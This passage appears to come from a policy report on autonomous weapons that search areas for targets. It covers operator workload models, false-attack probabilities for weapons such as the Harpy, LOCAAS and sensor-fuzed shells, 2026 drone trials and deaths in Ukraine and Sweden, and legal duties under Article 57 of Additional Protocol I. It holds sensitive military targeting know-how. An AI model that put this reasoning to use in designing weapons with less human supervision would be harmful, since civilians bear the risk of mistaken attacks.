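In the earlier farmland example, the fast weapon scans 308 square kilometres an hour and sends the operator about six false proposals an hour. Suppose the operator needs 20 seconds for each, including the time to switch from the previous task. If proposals arrive at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait as 20 × *u* / (2 × (1 − *u*)) seconds, where *u* is the share of time the operator is busy.

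| Weapons | False proposals an hour | Operator busy | Average wait before the operator looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62 | 34% | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 123 | 68% | 22 seconds |
| 25 | 154 | 86% | 59 seconds |
| 30 | 185 | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

A fixed limit such as "ten weapons per operator" is unreliable, because the workload is heaviest where there are the most objects to attack by mistake. One operator may be able to handle ten weapons in one area, but over ground with three times as many look-alikes, those ten send as many target proposals as 30 would in the first area, and one person can't keep up. An operator who falls behind may start to spend five seconds on each picture instead of 20, which clears the queue but weakens the check.

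Berman (2006) studied this trade-off at the US Naval Postgraduate School in *Modeling Cognitive and Tactical Aspects in Hunter-Killer Missions*. A hunter-killer is an aircraft that can both find and attack a target, and in this model a human operator controls it. The model is a Markov chain of engagements. In each engagement, the operator classifies an object, decides whether to fire and, if so, shoots.

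The operator has limited time to classify each object, and more time improves accuracy up to a point. The model includes experts and novices, who work at different speeds, and possible effects of stress. Spending more time on one object leaves less for the others, and munitions are also limited. In one scenario, a rocket launcher fires and then hides, so a slow decision can lose the target. Berman also compares shooting without tracking the results with checking the damage before shooting again, and treats the second as more efficient.

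### The damage a weapon can do before anyone corrects it

In his CNAS paper on operational risk, Paul Scharre judges a weapon by its "damage potential", the damage it could do if it went wrong, before a person could correct it. Damage potential grows with the destructive power of each attack, the number and speed of attacks, and the time until someone intervenes.

Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, all with the same seeker and the same software fault. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. It can make only one wrong attack, but its operators may be unable to recall it. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles. On one, a person approves each target and can stop after the first mistake. The other attacks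 without approval and could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

Suppose the drone carries six missiles and fires one a minute. A supervisor who needs two and a half minutes to notice the fault and stop the drone would be too late to prevent the first two or three attacks but could prevent the rest. This is a reason to keep a person involved even if they often miss the first error. In the 2003 Iraq war, people took part in both decisions to fire when US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. They did not prevent those mistakes, but CNAS credits them with stopping the system before it made many more.

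The argument is weaker for single-use weapons unless a commander launches many at once, as in the earlier example with 100. Even a low failure rate can lead to many wrong attacks, since a one in 10,000 chance per encounter would produce 200 over two million encounters.

### Testing the weapon or approving the attack

In the Technology and Society article, Cummings doubts that human control over each attack is worth much when people are tired, frightened or short of time. In 1994, two US F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. People were in control throughout, and one investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

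Cummings would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which has two parts. Before an attack, a senior person certifies that the target is legitimate and specifies under what conditions. Before the weapon enters service, tests must show that it identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people do in similar circumstances. Cummings argues that there would be an obligation to use a weapon that passed these tests. Manufacturers would also lose their legal protection from claims over battlefield accidents.

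Cummings thought in 2019 that cruise missiles met this demanding standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, but that weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets did not. The sharp loss of accuracy in unfamiliar scenes, described earlier, suggests this is still a problem. Cummings also accepts that engineers don't yet know how to predict when such software will misidentify something.

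Certification also depends on the target being correct. In May 1999, a US aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the coordinates were wrong and the intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. A perfect test record for the bomb would not have prevented this. A person watching the final approach can notice this kind of error, as happened in Serbia a few weeks earlier, when someone saw a church where the radar should have been.

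In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) call these two approaches direct and indirect control. They quote a US statement to the UN expert group that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little if any judgement. That is a good objection to treating approval as a formality, but it doesn't show that a tested weapon without an operator would do better. In its 2023 directive, the Department of Defense asked for both appropriate human judgement over the use of force and weapons that have performed well under realistic conditions.

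Cummings proposes comparing the weapon with a person working alone, but the most likely alternative to an unsupervised weapon is a person checking the weapon's proposals. A fairer trial would run the same scenes with the weapon alone and with an operator supervising it under a realistic data link, workload and abort window. If the operator caught few of the weapon's mistakes, the commander would gain little from the supervision and should limit the search area as if the weapon were alone. If the operator caught most of them, the unsupervised weapon could be more dangerous than the supervised one even if it outperformed an unaided person.

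## Weapons that have searched for their own targets

Militaries have sent few weapons to search an area and attack whatever matched a description. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the peace research institute SIPRI, found that most systems able to find and attack targets by themselves were defensive. Crews supervise these systems and let them fire automatically only when an incoming missile or shell leaves no time for a person to react. Loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to find and attack targets by themselves, and people set the loitering time, area and category of target in advance.

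That count leaves out some similar weapons. The US Navy had already retired a cruise missile that searched for ships, and several armies own artillery shells that pick out a vehicle within a small circular area. The table covers the older weapons.

| Weapon | Search area or time | Target profile | Likely look-alikes | What people fix before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Up to about 2,400 km² of sea, on the assumptions below | Radar echo of a large ship, sometimes with a warship's radar signals | Merchant ships | Expected position and search pattern |
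| Harpy | More than two and a half hours | Radar signals in a stored library | Civilian or friendly radars with similar signals | Area and library |
| Sensor-fuzed shell | A circle about 200 metres across for each submunition | Heat and shape of an armoured vehicle | Lorries, farm machinery, burning wrecks | Point of aim |
| LOCAAS | 15 minutes, about 25 square miles (65 km²) | Three-dimensional shape of a vehicle | Lorries of similar size | Area and vehicle types |
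| Brimstone, radar only | A zone set before launch | Radar echo of an armoured vehicle | Lorries, buses, farm machinery | The zone |
| SPICE-250 | The surroundings of a chosen target | Stored images and learned descriptions | Similar vehicles or buildings | The main target, and whether the bomb may go to another |

### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile for sinking Soviet warships at ranges of about 450 kilometres. The launching crew's radar did not reach that far, so they relied on a position reported by another source, such as an aircraft or a submarine. The missile took about half an hour to arrive, and a warship at 30 knots covers 28 kilometres in that time. Even if the reported position was exact, a ship on an unknown course could be anywhere in 2,400 square kilometres of sea.

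The missile flew low towards the target's expected position, switched on its radar and, if it detected nothing, followed a search pattern. It also carried a receiver that detected warships' radar, which could distinguish a cruiser from a freighter of the same size if the cruiser's radar was on.

The earlier open-sea example assumed one look-alike per 1,000 square kilometres and a 1 per cent false report rate, which gives a search of the whole circle a 2.4 per cent chance of a wrong attack if the target isn't there. In a shipping lane with one look-alike per ten square kilometres, the chance is 91 per cent. The chance is also 91 per cent on the open sea if the seeker classifies every merchant ship as a warship, which a simple radar seeker might well do when the cruiser is silent.

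The Navy withdrew the missile in the mid-1990s without having fired it in combat. Officers had doubted that they could be sure of hitting the right ship at such ranges with merchant ships nearby. But the Soviet fleet was also no longer a threat, and the Navy wanted its Tomahawks for targets on land. Either reason might have been enough, so the withdrawal is only weak evidence that the Navy rejected wide search itself.

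When the Navy returned to the problem, it shortened the time since the last sighting. In a 2015 test, an aircraft sent updates on a moving ship's position to a Tomahawk in flight, and the missile hit the ship. One minute after the last update, a ship travelling at 30 knots can be anywhere in an area of 2.7 square kilometres. After half an hour, that area is about 900 times larger.

### The Harpy

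The Harpy is a radar-hunting munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries. Its crew load a library of radar signals, choose an area and launch it from a truck. It circles the area and dives when it picks up a signal in the library. Radar operators can defeat many simpler anti-radar missiles by switching their radar off, but the Harpy can break off its dive and go back to circling. If fear of the Harpy keeps the radar off for two hours, the attacker's aircraft may get through even if the Harpy never hits the radar.

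If the weapon flew over new ground at 185 kilometres an hour for two and a half hours, and could detect a radar up to ten kilometres away on either side, it would search about 9,250 square kilometres. To meet a 1 per cent ceiling on the false attack probability, it could make no more than one wrong declaration per 920,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of France and Germany together. The camera software described earlier makes wrong declarations far more often than that.

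A library of radar signals may come much closer to matching only the intended targets, because a radar that guides missiles transmits on particular frequencies and in particular pulse patterns, and few civilian devices do the same. The likely sources of false matches are an air traffic control radar with similar signals, a friendly radar of the same make, or a cheap transmitter that the enemy has set up as a decoy. Planners can list the first two in advance, since radars are few and their owners mostly know where they are.

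The radar signal that the Harpy detects identifies only the transmitter. If soldiers have parked the radar beside a block of flats, the Harpy receives the same signal as it would in a desert.

Israel has sold the Harpy to several countries, including China. A later model, the Harop, adds a camera and a data link so that an operator can choose targets that aren't transmitting. The manufacturer thus reserved unsupervised attacks for the targets with the most distinctive signal and had an operator choose the others. Neither the manufacturer nor the buyers have published hit rates or the number of attacks on the wrong targets.

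### Shells that search a small circle

The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS are artillery shells that each release two submunitions high above the target. Each submunition spins as it falls, so its sensors sweep the ground in a spiral. If they detect something that matches an armoured vehicle, the submunition fires a metal slug into its roof; otherwise, the submunition destroys itself.

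A circle 200 metres across covers 0.03 square kilometres, a sixteenth of the area allowed in the farmland example under a 1 per cent ceiling. With that example's figures, each submunition has about a one in 1,600 chance of a wrong attack. The risk rises sharply if a lorry is known to be inside the circle, because the 1 per cent false report rate then applies to that lorry.

Because the search circle is so small, the target report must be accurate and recent. For the target to be inside the circle 95 per cent of the time, the combined error of the report and the shell must have a CEP of no more than about 48 metres. A vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour leaves the circle in nine seconds, and a shell may fly for a minute. These shells therefore suit parked guns and halted columns. The gunners can check a map of the whole search area before firing.

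The United States fired a similar shell, SADARM, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Army credited a little over 100 rounds with destroying 48 vehicles. Each round held two submunitions, so about one submunition in five destroyed a vehicle. This is one of the few combat hit rates for this kind of weapon, but it counts only destroyed military equipment and doesn't show how many of the other submunitions found nothing, missed, or hit a vehicle that was already burning.

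Governments have mostly accepted these weapons. The 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target and meets certain other conditions. Germany has since supplied SMArt shells to Ukraine.

The CBU-105, a related American bomb dropped from aircraft, shows the limits of that acceptance. It scatters 40 sensor-equipped warheads over a much larger area than a shell covers. Human Rights Watch documented that the Saudi-led coalition used it near villages in Yemen in 2015, and found warheads that had neither attacked a vehicle nor destroyed themselves.

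### LOCAAS

The small munition in Marzolf's calculation of search areas was the US Air Force's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS. It had wings, a small jet engine and a laser sensor that measured the shapes of objects on the ground. The developers planned no link that would let an operator take part in the attack, largely to save money.

On the earlier farmland, the 65 square kilometres searched by LOCAAS would contain about 130 look-alikes. With a 1 per cent false report rate and no target present, the chance of a wrong attack would be 73 per cent. To keep that chance at 1 per cent, the software could mistake only one look-alike in about 13,000 for a target. In an empty desert with one look-alike per 100 square kilometres, a 1 per cent false report rate would be good enough, because the chance of a wrong attack would be only 0.6 per cent. LOCAAS would have been a reasonable weapon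 for hunting Scuds in western Iraq but very dangerous in most of Europe.

The Air Force never fielded it. Marzolf wanted a loitering successor, the low-cost persistent area dominance munition, to be already circling when a launcher emerged. In his account, this had not been possible before because crewed aircraft could not carry enough fuel to wait deep in enemy territory, and intelligence staff could not predict well enough where the enemy would act.

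Waiting adds a risk that the area formula leaves out, because new look-alikes arrive. If ten lorries an hour drive through the searched area, a munition that waits three hours has 30 pass through its search area. At a 1 per cent false report rate, those lorries alone create a 26 per cent chance of a wrong attack, even if the area is a single crossroads. A loitering weapon therefore needs a time limit as much as a boundary.

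### Brimstone and SPICE-250

The British Brimstone missile was originally designed to attack Soviet tank columns. An aircraft would fire several towards an area, and each missile would use its radar to search for echoes that matched armoured vehicles. The crew could limit the search to a set zone, which kept the missile from attacking friendly troops on the way, and the missile would destroy itself if it found no target there.

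The rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to control the attack, which ruled out the radar-only missile. In 2008 Britain bought a modified version that can also follow a laser spot, so a member of the aircrew or a soldier on the ground can point the laser at a particular vehicle. The rules seem to have led to this change, but they weren't the only reason for it. The Taliban had no tanks and used pickup trucks and motorcycles. A radar profile for armour would miss these vehicles, and no profile could distinguish them from those of farmers.

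The British air force still used the original mode three years after it had paid for a laser version of the missile. In September 2011, its Tornado aircraft fired a salvo of the radar-only missiles, with no person guiding them, at a group of Libyan government armoured vehicles in open desert near Sebha.

The SPICE-250 is an Israeli glide bomb that compares its camera's view with stored images to find a target people have chosen. In 2019 its maker, Rafael, added software that recognises types of target. If the bomb cannot find or reach its main target, it may go to a secondary one, depending on rules the user sets. Some settings limit the bomb to the object the crew picked, while others may let it look for a substitute. Observers cannot tell from the explosion alone which setting a crew used, so the bomb's technical description is little help in establishing how autonomously anyone has used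 it.

### Finishing an attack without a link

Most of the autonomy in the war between Russia and Ukraine begins after a person has picked the target. Lone operators still fly most small Ukrainian attack drones one at a time, according to Resilience Media. An operator finds a vehicle on the video and marks it, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it if jamming cuts the signal in the last few hundred metres. This is called terminal guidance, and it works much like lock-on before launch, except that the drone is already in the air when the operator marks the target.

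In August 2026 Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, described drones of this kind to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал. Its report, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), says that they can complete an attack after Russian jamming has broken the link. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, likewise says that until then machine vision had been used at scale only to lock onto targets after an operator had chosen them.

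Better target recognition is changing the operator's part in that choice. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. No operator any more"), an October 2026 article by Мартищенко, quotes praise for software that detects a target a kilometre away and frames it before the pilot can see it. A pilot who then approves the frame has formally chosen the target, but the software found it and the pilot may have had little to check it against.

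A camera with a 60-degree field of view that detects vehicles a kilometre ahead covers about half a square kilometre at once, which was the search limit for an unsupervised weapon in the farmland example. If the pilot confirms whatever the software marks, the drone is close to searching an area of that size without supervision each time it turns its camera.

Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military officials say people still make the decision to use lethal force, while developers warn that autonomous weapons are getting closer. Both can be true, since a last-second approval is still a human decision, though perhaps not a very meaningful one.

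### Drones that chose for themselves in Ukraine

The earliest deaths from such weapons now on public record came from a Ukrainian test. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss site Watson, reported in June 2026 that a Ukrainian unit had used autonomous drones about two years earlier to kill Russian soldiers and destroy a lorry. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the drone maker who supplied the technology, had described the attack at a press event. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian report based on New Scientist, says he insisted that it was a test and that nobody put the method into wider use.

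This is a maker's account of his own product, given two years later, though admitting deaths is not an obvious way to promote it. A hit rate can't be calculated from one destroyed lorry without the number of launches. The account does contradict the statement in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) that both sides had previously used AI only to hit a target an operator had chosen.

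In the best documented case, a small winged Russian drone called a Molniya ("Lightning") exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian investigators believe that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and let its software pick the final target there. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone's developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks.

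The investigators have several kinds of evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas to receive an operator's signal, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. The Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside, which cost a few hundred dollars, held both the terrain images that kept each drone on course and the code listing what it could recognise. New York Times reporters photographed the same type of computer in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what it was. Meduza points out that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

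The missing antennas and the code are stronger evidence of autonomous targeting than the computer module. Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, in August. Robotics firms use it in many kinds of machines, so finding it in a weapon shows that the weapon could run recognition software, but not that it chose a target.

In this report's terms, the Zaporizhzhia drone, which news reports call fully autonomous, was somewhere between terminal guidance and area search. People chose the place, and the software was to choose an object within it. If the station's forecourt was 100 metres across, the search area was under a hundredth of a square kilometre, smaller than that of a sensor-fuzed shell. A lawyer using the American definitions could argue that the weapon was semi-autonomous because an operator had selected a discrete target group,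 "the tanks at this station".

The drone failed to get round a building near the station. According to the New York Times account relayed by Tu.no, it hit a wall and the debris killed the three people. As far as anyone knows, the software did not mistake one object for another, so even perfect recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them. The planners had chosen a petrol station in a city and a target profile of flammable gas tanks.

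Neither side has published how many of the drones in the attack reached a tank. Some exploded and others came down almost intact. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Ukrainian officials date Russia's tests in Zaporizhzhia to May. Ukraine is also testing target-selecting systems in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths from those trials had come to light by late August.

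Isolated tests of fully autonomous drones could soon become common practice. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them does not yet exist but is plausible within a few years. She expects the pressure to field them to push aside human judgement about civilians. Low costs support her forecast, since a computer that lets a drone operate without a link to its operator costs less than many mobile phones.

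### The Swedish test

In September 2026 several outlets reported that a Swedish drone had picked its own target and bombed it. The flight took place in January on a snow-covered test range at Karlskoga. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) describes a small BAE Systems drone, the ALMA, running software from Scaleout. The drone detected several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

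Headlines called the drone "NATO-backed" because the company, a spin-off from the university, had won a place in a NATO programme the year before (Uppsala University, *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO*, 2025), but NATO did not run the test.

People had a larger role in the flight than the headlines suggested. They defined the mission and pressed the start button. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout, though nobody needed to step in. The software also depended on a map that people had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). The flight was therefore a supervised area search, on a range with no civilians.

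The company had published its own account in February. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a drone that covered five kilometres at −18°C and looked for three kinds of vehicle: a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. At the stated speed of about 20 metres a second, five kilometres takes roughly four minutes. This account names a different aircraft, the Airolit S1, and engineering vehicles are not on its list, so it may describe another flight from the same demonstration. It also speaks of having no network connection, whereas the press reports mention an unbroken link. (Karlskoga is some 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle, so the "arctic" in the company's account refers to the weather.)

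Scaleout reports that the drone worked out a target's position to within one or two metres. This figure measures how accurately the drone locates a target, not how reliably it identifies one, but misidentifying a target can also cause a location error. The software judges distance by comparing how large an object looks with how large that type of object really is. If it mistakes a 16-metre fuel tanker for a 12-metre launcher, it will put the tanker at three-quarters of its true distance.

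The drone also ranks everything it has detected and pursues whatever scores highest. Ranking can make false reports more harmful. Suppose a commander values launchers above supply lorries, and the drone has correctly found a lorry when it mistakes a tanker for a launcher. The tanker goes to the top of the list, and the drone leaves the lorry, a real target, to attack it. When several vehicle types are in view, the false report rate for the most valued type matters most.

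The company gives no hit rate and no count of wrong declarations, and says that heavy fog made detection harder for its models. BAE's press release about the event did not mention a strike. If the drone made one attempt and succeeded, its true success rate could be anything above 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The test shows that cheap onboard hardware can carry out the whole sequence from search to attack, but it is still unknown how often it would attack the wrong vehicle on a road with traffic.

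### American trials

American trials in 2026 instead gave each operator more weapons. On 13 January, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator used Auterion's software to send three armed drones against three separate targets at once. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026) relays the company's claim that this was a world first. Like sensor-fuzed shells, the drones carried warheads that form a slug of metal to pierce armour.

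In Auterion's test, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of lethal force, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. The drones handled navigation, formation and guidance, but their software didn't search for the targets. The company itself reported three hits from three drones, against targets on a range.

In August soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, tested drones and robotic vehicles for clearing a path through obstacles in an exercise called Project Sandhills 2.0. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, reports that soldiers planned the drones' routes themselves and that a turret for shooting down drones fired only with a person's authorisation. The US Army is setting up a command for autonomous systems and wants to begin fielding "autonomous fires" by fiscal year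 2028, a phrase that could cover anything from self-loading guns to weapons that search for targets. None of these trials amounted to an area search, and they show more about the workload problem than the search problem.

### Few look-alikes, few civilians and a distinctive signal

One theory is that militaries let weapons search wide areas where there were few look-alikes or civilians and the target gave off a distinctive signal. Looking at automated weapons in general, Sari similarly observes that militaries have used them mainly against things that are military by nature, such as missiles and aircraft, where civilians are mostly absent.

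The Harpy fits the pattern best, because it searches by far the widest area of any weapon here known to have entered lasting service, and its target emits a signal that identifies it. Brimstone is almost a natural experiment, since Britain let the missile's radar choose among tanks in the Libyan desert but required a person to designate vehicles in Afghanistan. LOCAAS fits loosely. It combined a wide search with a target that looks much like a lorry, and the Air Force abandoned it. Shells fit in another way, because the circle they search is too small to contain many look-alikes.

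The anti-ship Tomahawk fits this pattern less well. The Navy withdrew it even though the open ocean has few look-alikes and hardly any bystanders. A ship's radar echo is not very distinctive, and one wrong attack could kill a whole merchant crew, which may partly explain the withdrawal. The end of the Cold War explains it at least as well, since the Navy had kept the missile in service for a decade despite those drawbacks.

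Yemen and Zaporizhzhia fit the theory worst. In both places, people used weapons that pick their own targets, and they used them close to civilians. A propane tank also emits no signal that marks it as military. The theory can still hold in a narrower form, because neither case involved a wide search like the Harpy's. The Zaporizhzhia drone had perhaps a forecourt to search, but it had no limit on the harm around the target, and a small search area does not provide one.

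The number of cases is also small, and militaries choose which ones become public. The public cases would not include a weapon that failed in secret trials, or one whose wrong attacks nobody traced to its software. Ukrainian investigators could describe the Molniya's target profile only because some of the drones failed to explode and their data was unencrypted.

A rival explanation for the recent cases is that armies remove the operator when the data link fails and the replacement is cheap. This accounts for LOCAAS's missing data link and for the drones in Ukraine, neither of which the first theory explains well. If autonomous search is accepted because the risk to civilians is low, it should stay in deserts, at sea and against radars, whereas if it depends on jamming and price, it will spread to wherever jamming is worst, including cities near a front line. The events of 2026 favour the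 second prediction, but the evidence so far is limited to a few experimental drones.

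## Legal duties and military rules on delegated search

Most of the law that governs autonomous search predates autonomous weapons. Its main source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but lawyers generally regard its duty to verify a target as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

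### The duties in Article 57

If staff have a recent photograph of the missile launcher, they can carry out each duty for one vehicle in one place, but a commander who sends a weapon to search a district for a launcher has no particular vehicle to examine.

| Duty | Launcher in a recent photograph | Launcher somewhere in a district |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | An analyst examines the truck | Nobody has yet seen the object the weapon will attack |
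| Choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | Staff fit the warhead and approach to one site | One warhead has to suit every site in the area |
| Refrain from an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Staff estimate the harm around one aimpoint | There is no aimpoint yet |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military, or the harm would be excessive | Someone watching can call it off, if there is a link | A person or the software has to notice the problem after launch |
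| Warn civilians, if circumstances permit | Staff know who lives nearby | Staff would have to warn the whole district |
| Choose the least dangerous of several equally useful targets | Staff compare the known targets | The weapon has to find the targets first |

A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations. Sari recounts that states rejected a stricter draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military. An attacker who did everything feasible and still hit a fuel tanker has therefore not necessarily broken the duty to verify.

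The third duty is proportionality, which requires the attacker to weigh the expected civilian harm against the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both depend on the particular target. Destroying a launcher about to fire at a city brings a greater military advantage than destroying one with a broken engine, and the harm depends on who is nearby.

States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. British doctrine gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief in good faith. Under an influential Red Cross commentary from 1987, attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, which many lawyers consider unrealistic. Only the Norwegian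 standard translates directly into a probability, of just over 50 per cent. Sari considers a fixed threshold a mistake, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on how bad a misidentification would be.

### Sari's four parts of verification

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, reads the Article 57 duty to verify "the objectives to be attacked" as referring to particular people or objects. It isn't enough to know that rocket launchers as a class are military objectives, because that doesn't show whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. He supports this reading with court decisions, including the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over the siege of Sarajevo. The judges refused to treat attacks as lawful just because of the kind of zone they took place in, and insisted on a case-by-case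 assessment. A commander therefore can't make every long vehicle in a district a lawful target by calling the district a launcher area.

The next step in the argument divides verification into four parts:

1. gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings
2. judging how reliable that information is
3. classifying the object in law, for example as a military objective
4. confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one that the earlier work was about (Sari calls this "individuation").

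In an ordinary planned attack, NATO spreads these duties over several stages. Analysts build a file on the target, and other staff test the intelligence in it. Lawyers advise on whether an attack would be lawful, and a formal review then validates the target. These stages deal with the target as the file describes it, perhaps days or weeks before the attack. The duties are complete only when the crew positively identify the actual object just before they attack it.

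In an area search, staff can at least begin the first three parts before launch by gathering intelligence on the district, checking it, and deciding that launchers of a certain model are military objectives. The fourth part has to wait until the weapon finds something. Sari concludes that an attacker cannot complete the duty of verification at launch, and that the duty continues while the weapon searches.

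The proportionality judgement then has to continue too, because staff can't compare harm and advantage for an object that nobody has chosen. The same applies to choosing the least harmful method of attack and, if the weapon finds more than one target, choosing between them.

The last step is the most controversial. Article 57 addresses people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but Sari reads it as not restricting the tools they may use. On this reading, software may carry out any part of verification that it can perform to the standard the law sets for people. In case of doubt, the Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian, and that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not a military objective. Software could apply these presumptions by holding fire whenever its confidence in a match is too low.

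He qualifies this by saying that if a person could feasibly check the target, and would do it more reliably than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires that person's involvement, other things being equal. The duty may not require it if the delay would destroy the military advantage and the machine is good enough. In either case, the people who planned the attack remain responsible.

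### Direct signals and learned substitutes

Sari compares two kinds of weapon to show how the software's share of verification can grow. With the first, the radar-hunting Harpy, people decide in advance that hostile air defence radars are lawful targets. The weapon then confirms a target by detecting a hostile signal, the same feature that defines the category. Its software therefore applies the operator's classification directly and makes few other determinations.

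The second is modelled on the SPICE-250 bomb but is given a wider task than that bomb normally has. Sari imagines sending such a weapon to search for mobile air defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. It has to classify each vehicle it sees, rank the ones that qualify and track the one it chooses until impact. A self-propelled gun is a military objective because it is a weapon. The software can't detect this, so it relies on learned features of shape and texture instead.

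The reliability of the match depends on the substitute. In Shaya's radar tests, the software had learned to recognise vehicles partly by the ground around them. A weapon using such software could match its profile with high confidence for a legally irrelevant reason. Sari adds that if the software also adjusted its own target profile after launch, it would be hard to say whether it was applying the operator's legal classification or making a new one.

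The contrast is convincing for verification but does little for proportionality, since a radar's signal gives the Harpy no information about who is nearby.

### Judging the harm after launch

Sari identifies three ways to deal with proportionality once the weapon has found a target. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, who makes the judgement. This takes time and a working data link, and the abort window may be too short. The software could make the judgement instead, but almost all lawyers agree that current AI can't weigh civilian lives against military advantage. The third way is to program the weapon to break off whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects nearby, so that no proportionality judgement is needed. This is less technically demanding, but the weapon would be much less useful, and few inhabited places are free of civilian property.

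Sari gives too little weight to a fourth possibility, that a commander can know an attack won't cause excessive harm without knowing exactly how much harm it will do. The worst-point test described earlier can establish this if nobody is within reach of the warhead even at the worst point in the area. Most of the judgement would then be complete before launch, though the duty to cancel would continue afterwards because a family might drive into the area.

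Like other estimates of collateral damage, the test leaves out people in a vehicle that the weapon mistakes for the launcher. Some lawyers nevertheless accept advance judgements of this kind. Marco Sassòli, whom Sari cites, thinks planners may be far from the attack in time and place if they set the parameters and make sure the weapon has the information to apply them. Daniele Amoroso thinks proportionality can be settled at the planning stage only for planned attacks by weapons that can't loiter. A 2021 study from the peace research institute SIPRI treated how long an assessment stays valid after launch as an open question.

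### The Red Cross position

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is the fullest statement of the opposing view. The ICRC, which promotes and interprets the laws of war, holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine, although machines may carry out technical tasks. Because an autonomous weapon acts without human intervention once activated, people must make the legal assessments before activating it.

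On this view, the attack begins when someone activates the weapon. The ICRC points to the 1996 rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine. A commander must therefore ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. The commander must also account for any changes they could reasonably foresee.

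That would be impossible for a long search of a varied area, and the ICRC accepts this. It proposes a treaty with strict limits that would keep the number of possible outcomes small enough for a person to assess:

- Targets should be objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to move troops is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way, and a weapon looking for such lorries could attack similar ones full of people who are fleeing.
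- Weapons should never target people. A soldier's status can change within seconds, through a wound or a surrender, and a target profile can't reliably capture that.
- The treaty should limit duration, area and the number of attacks.
- Weapons should operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person should supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it in time. If that isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

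The ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects a user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It expects this ban to cover many weapons that rely on machine learning. The ban would probably not cover the Harpy, with its signal library, but it might cover a SPICE-type weapon with learned profiles.

Sari objects that this position contradicts itself. If people must complete every legal assessment before launch, and nobody can confirm the individual target until the weapon finds it, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states don't. Sari also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones, since matching an object to a profile is both a measurement and part of verification.

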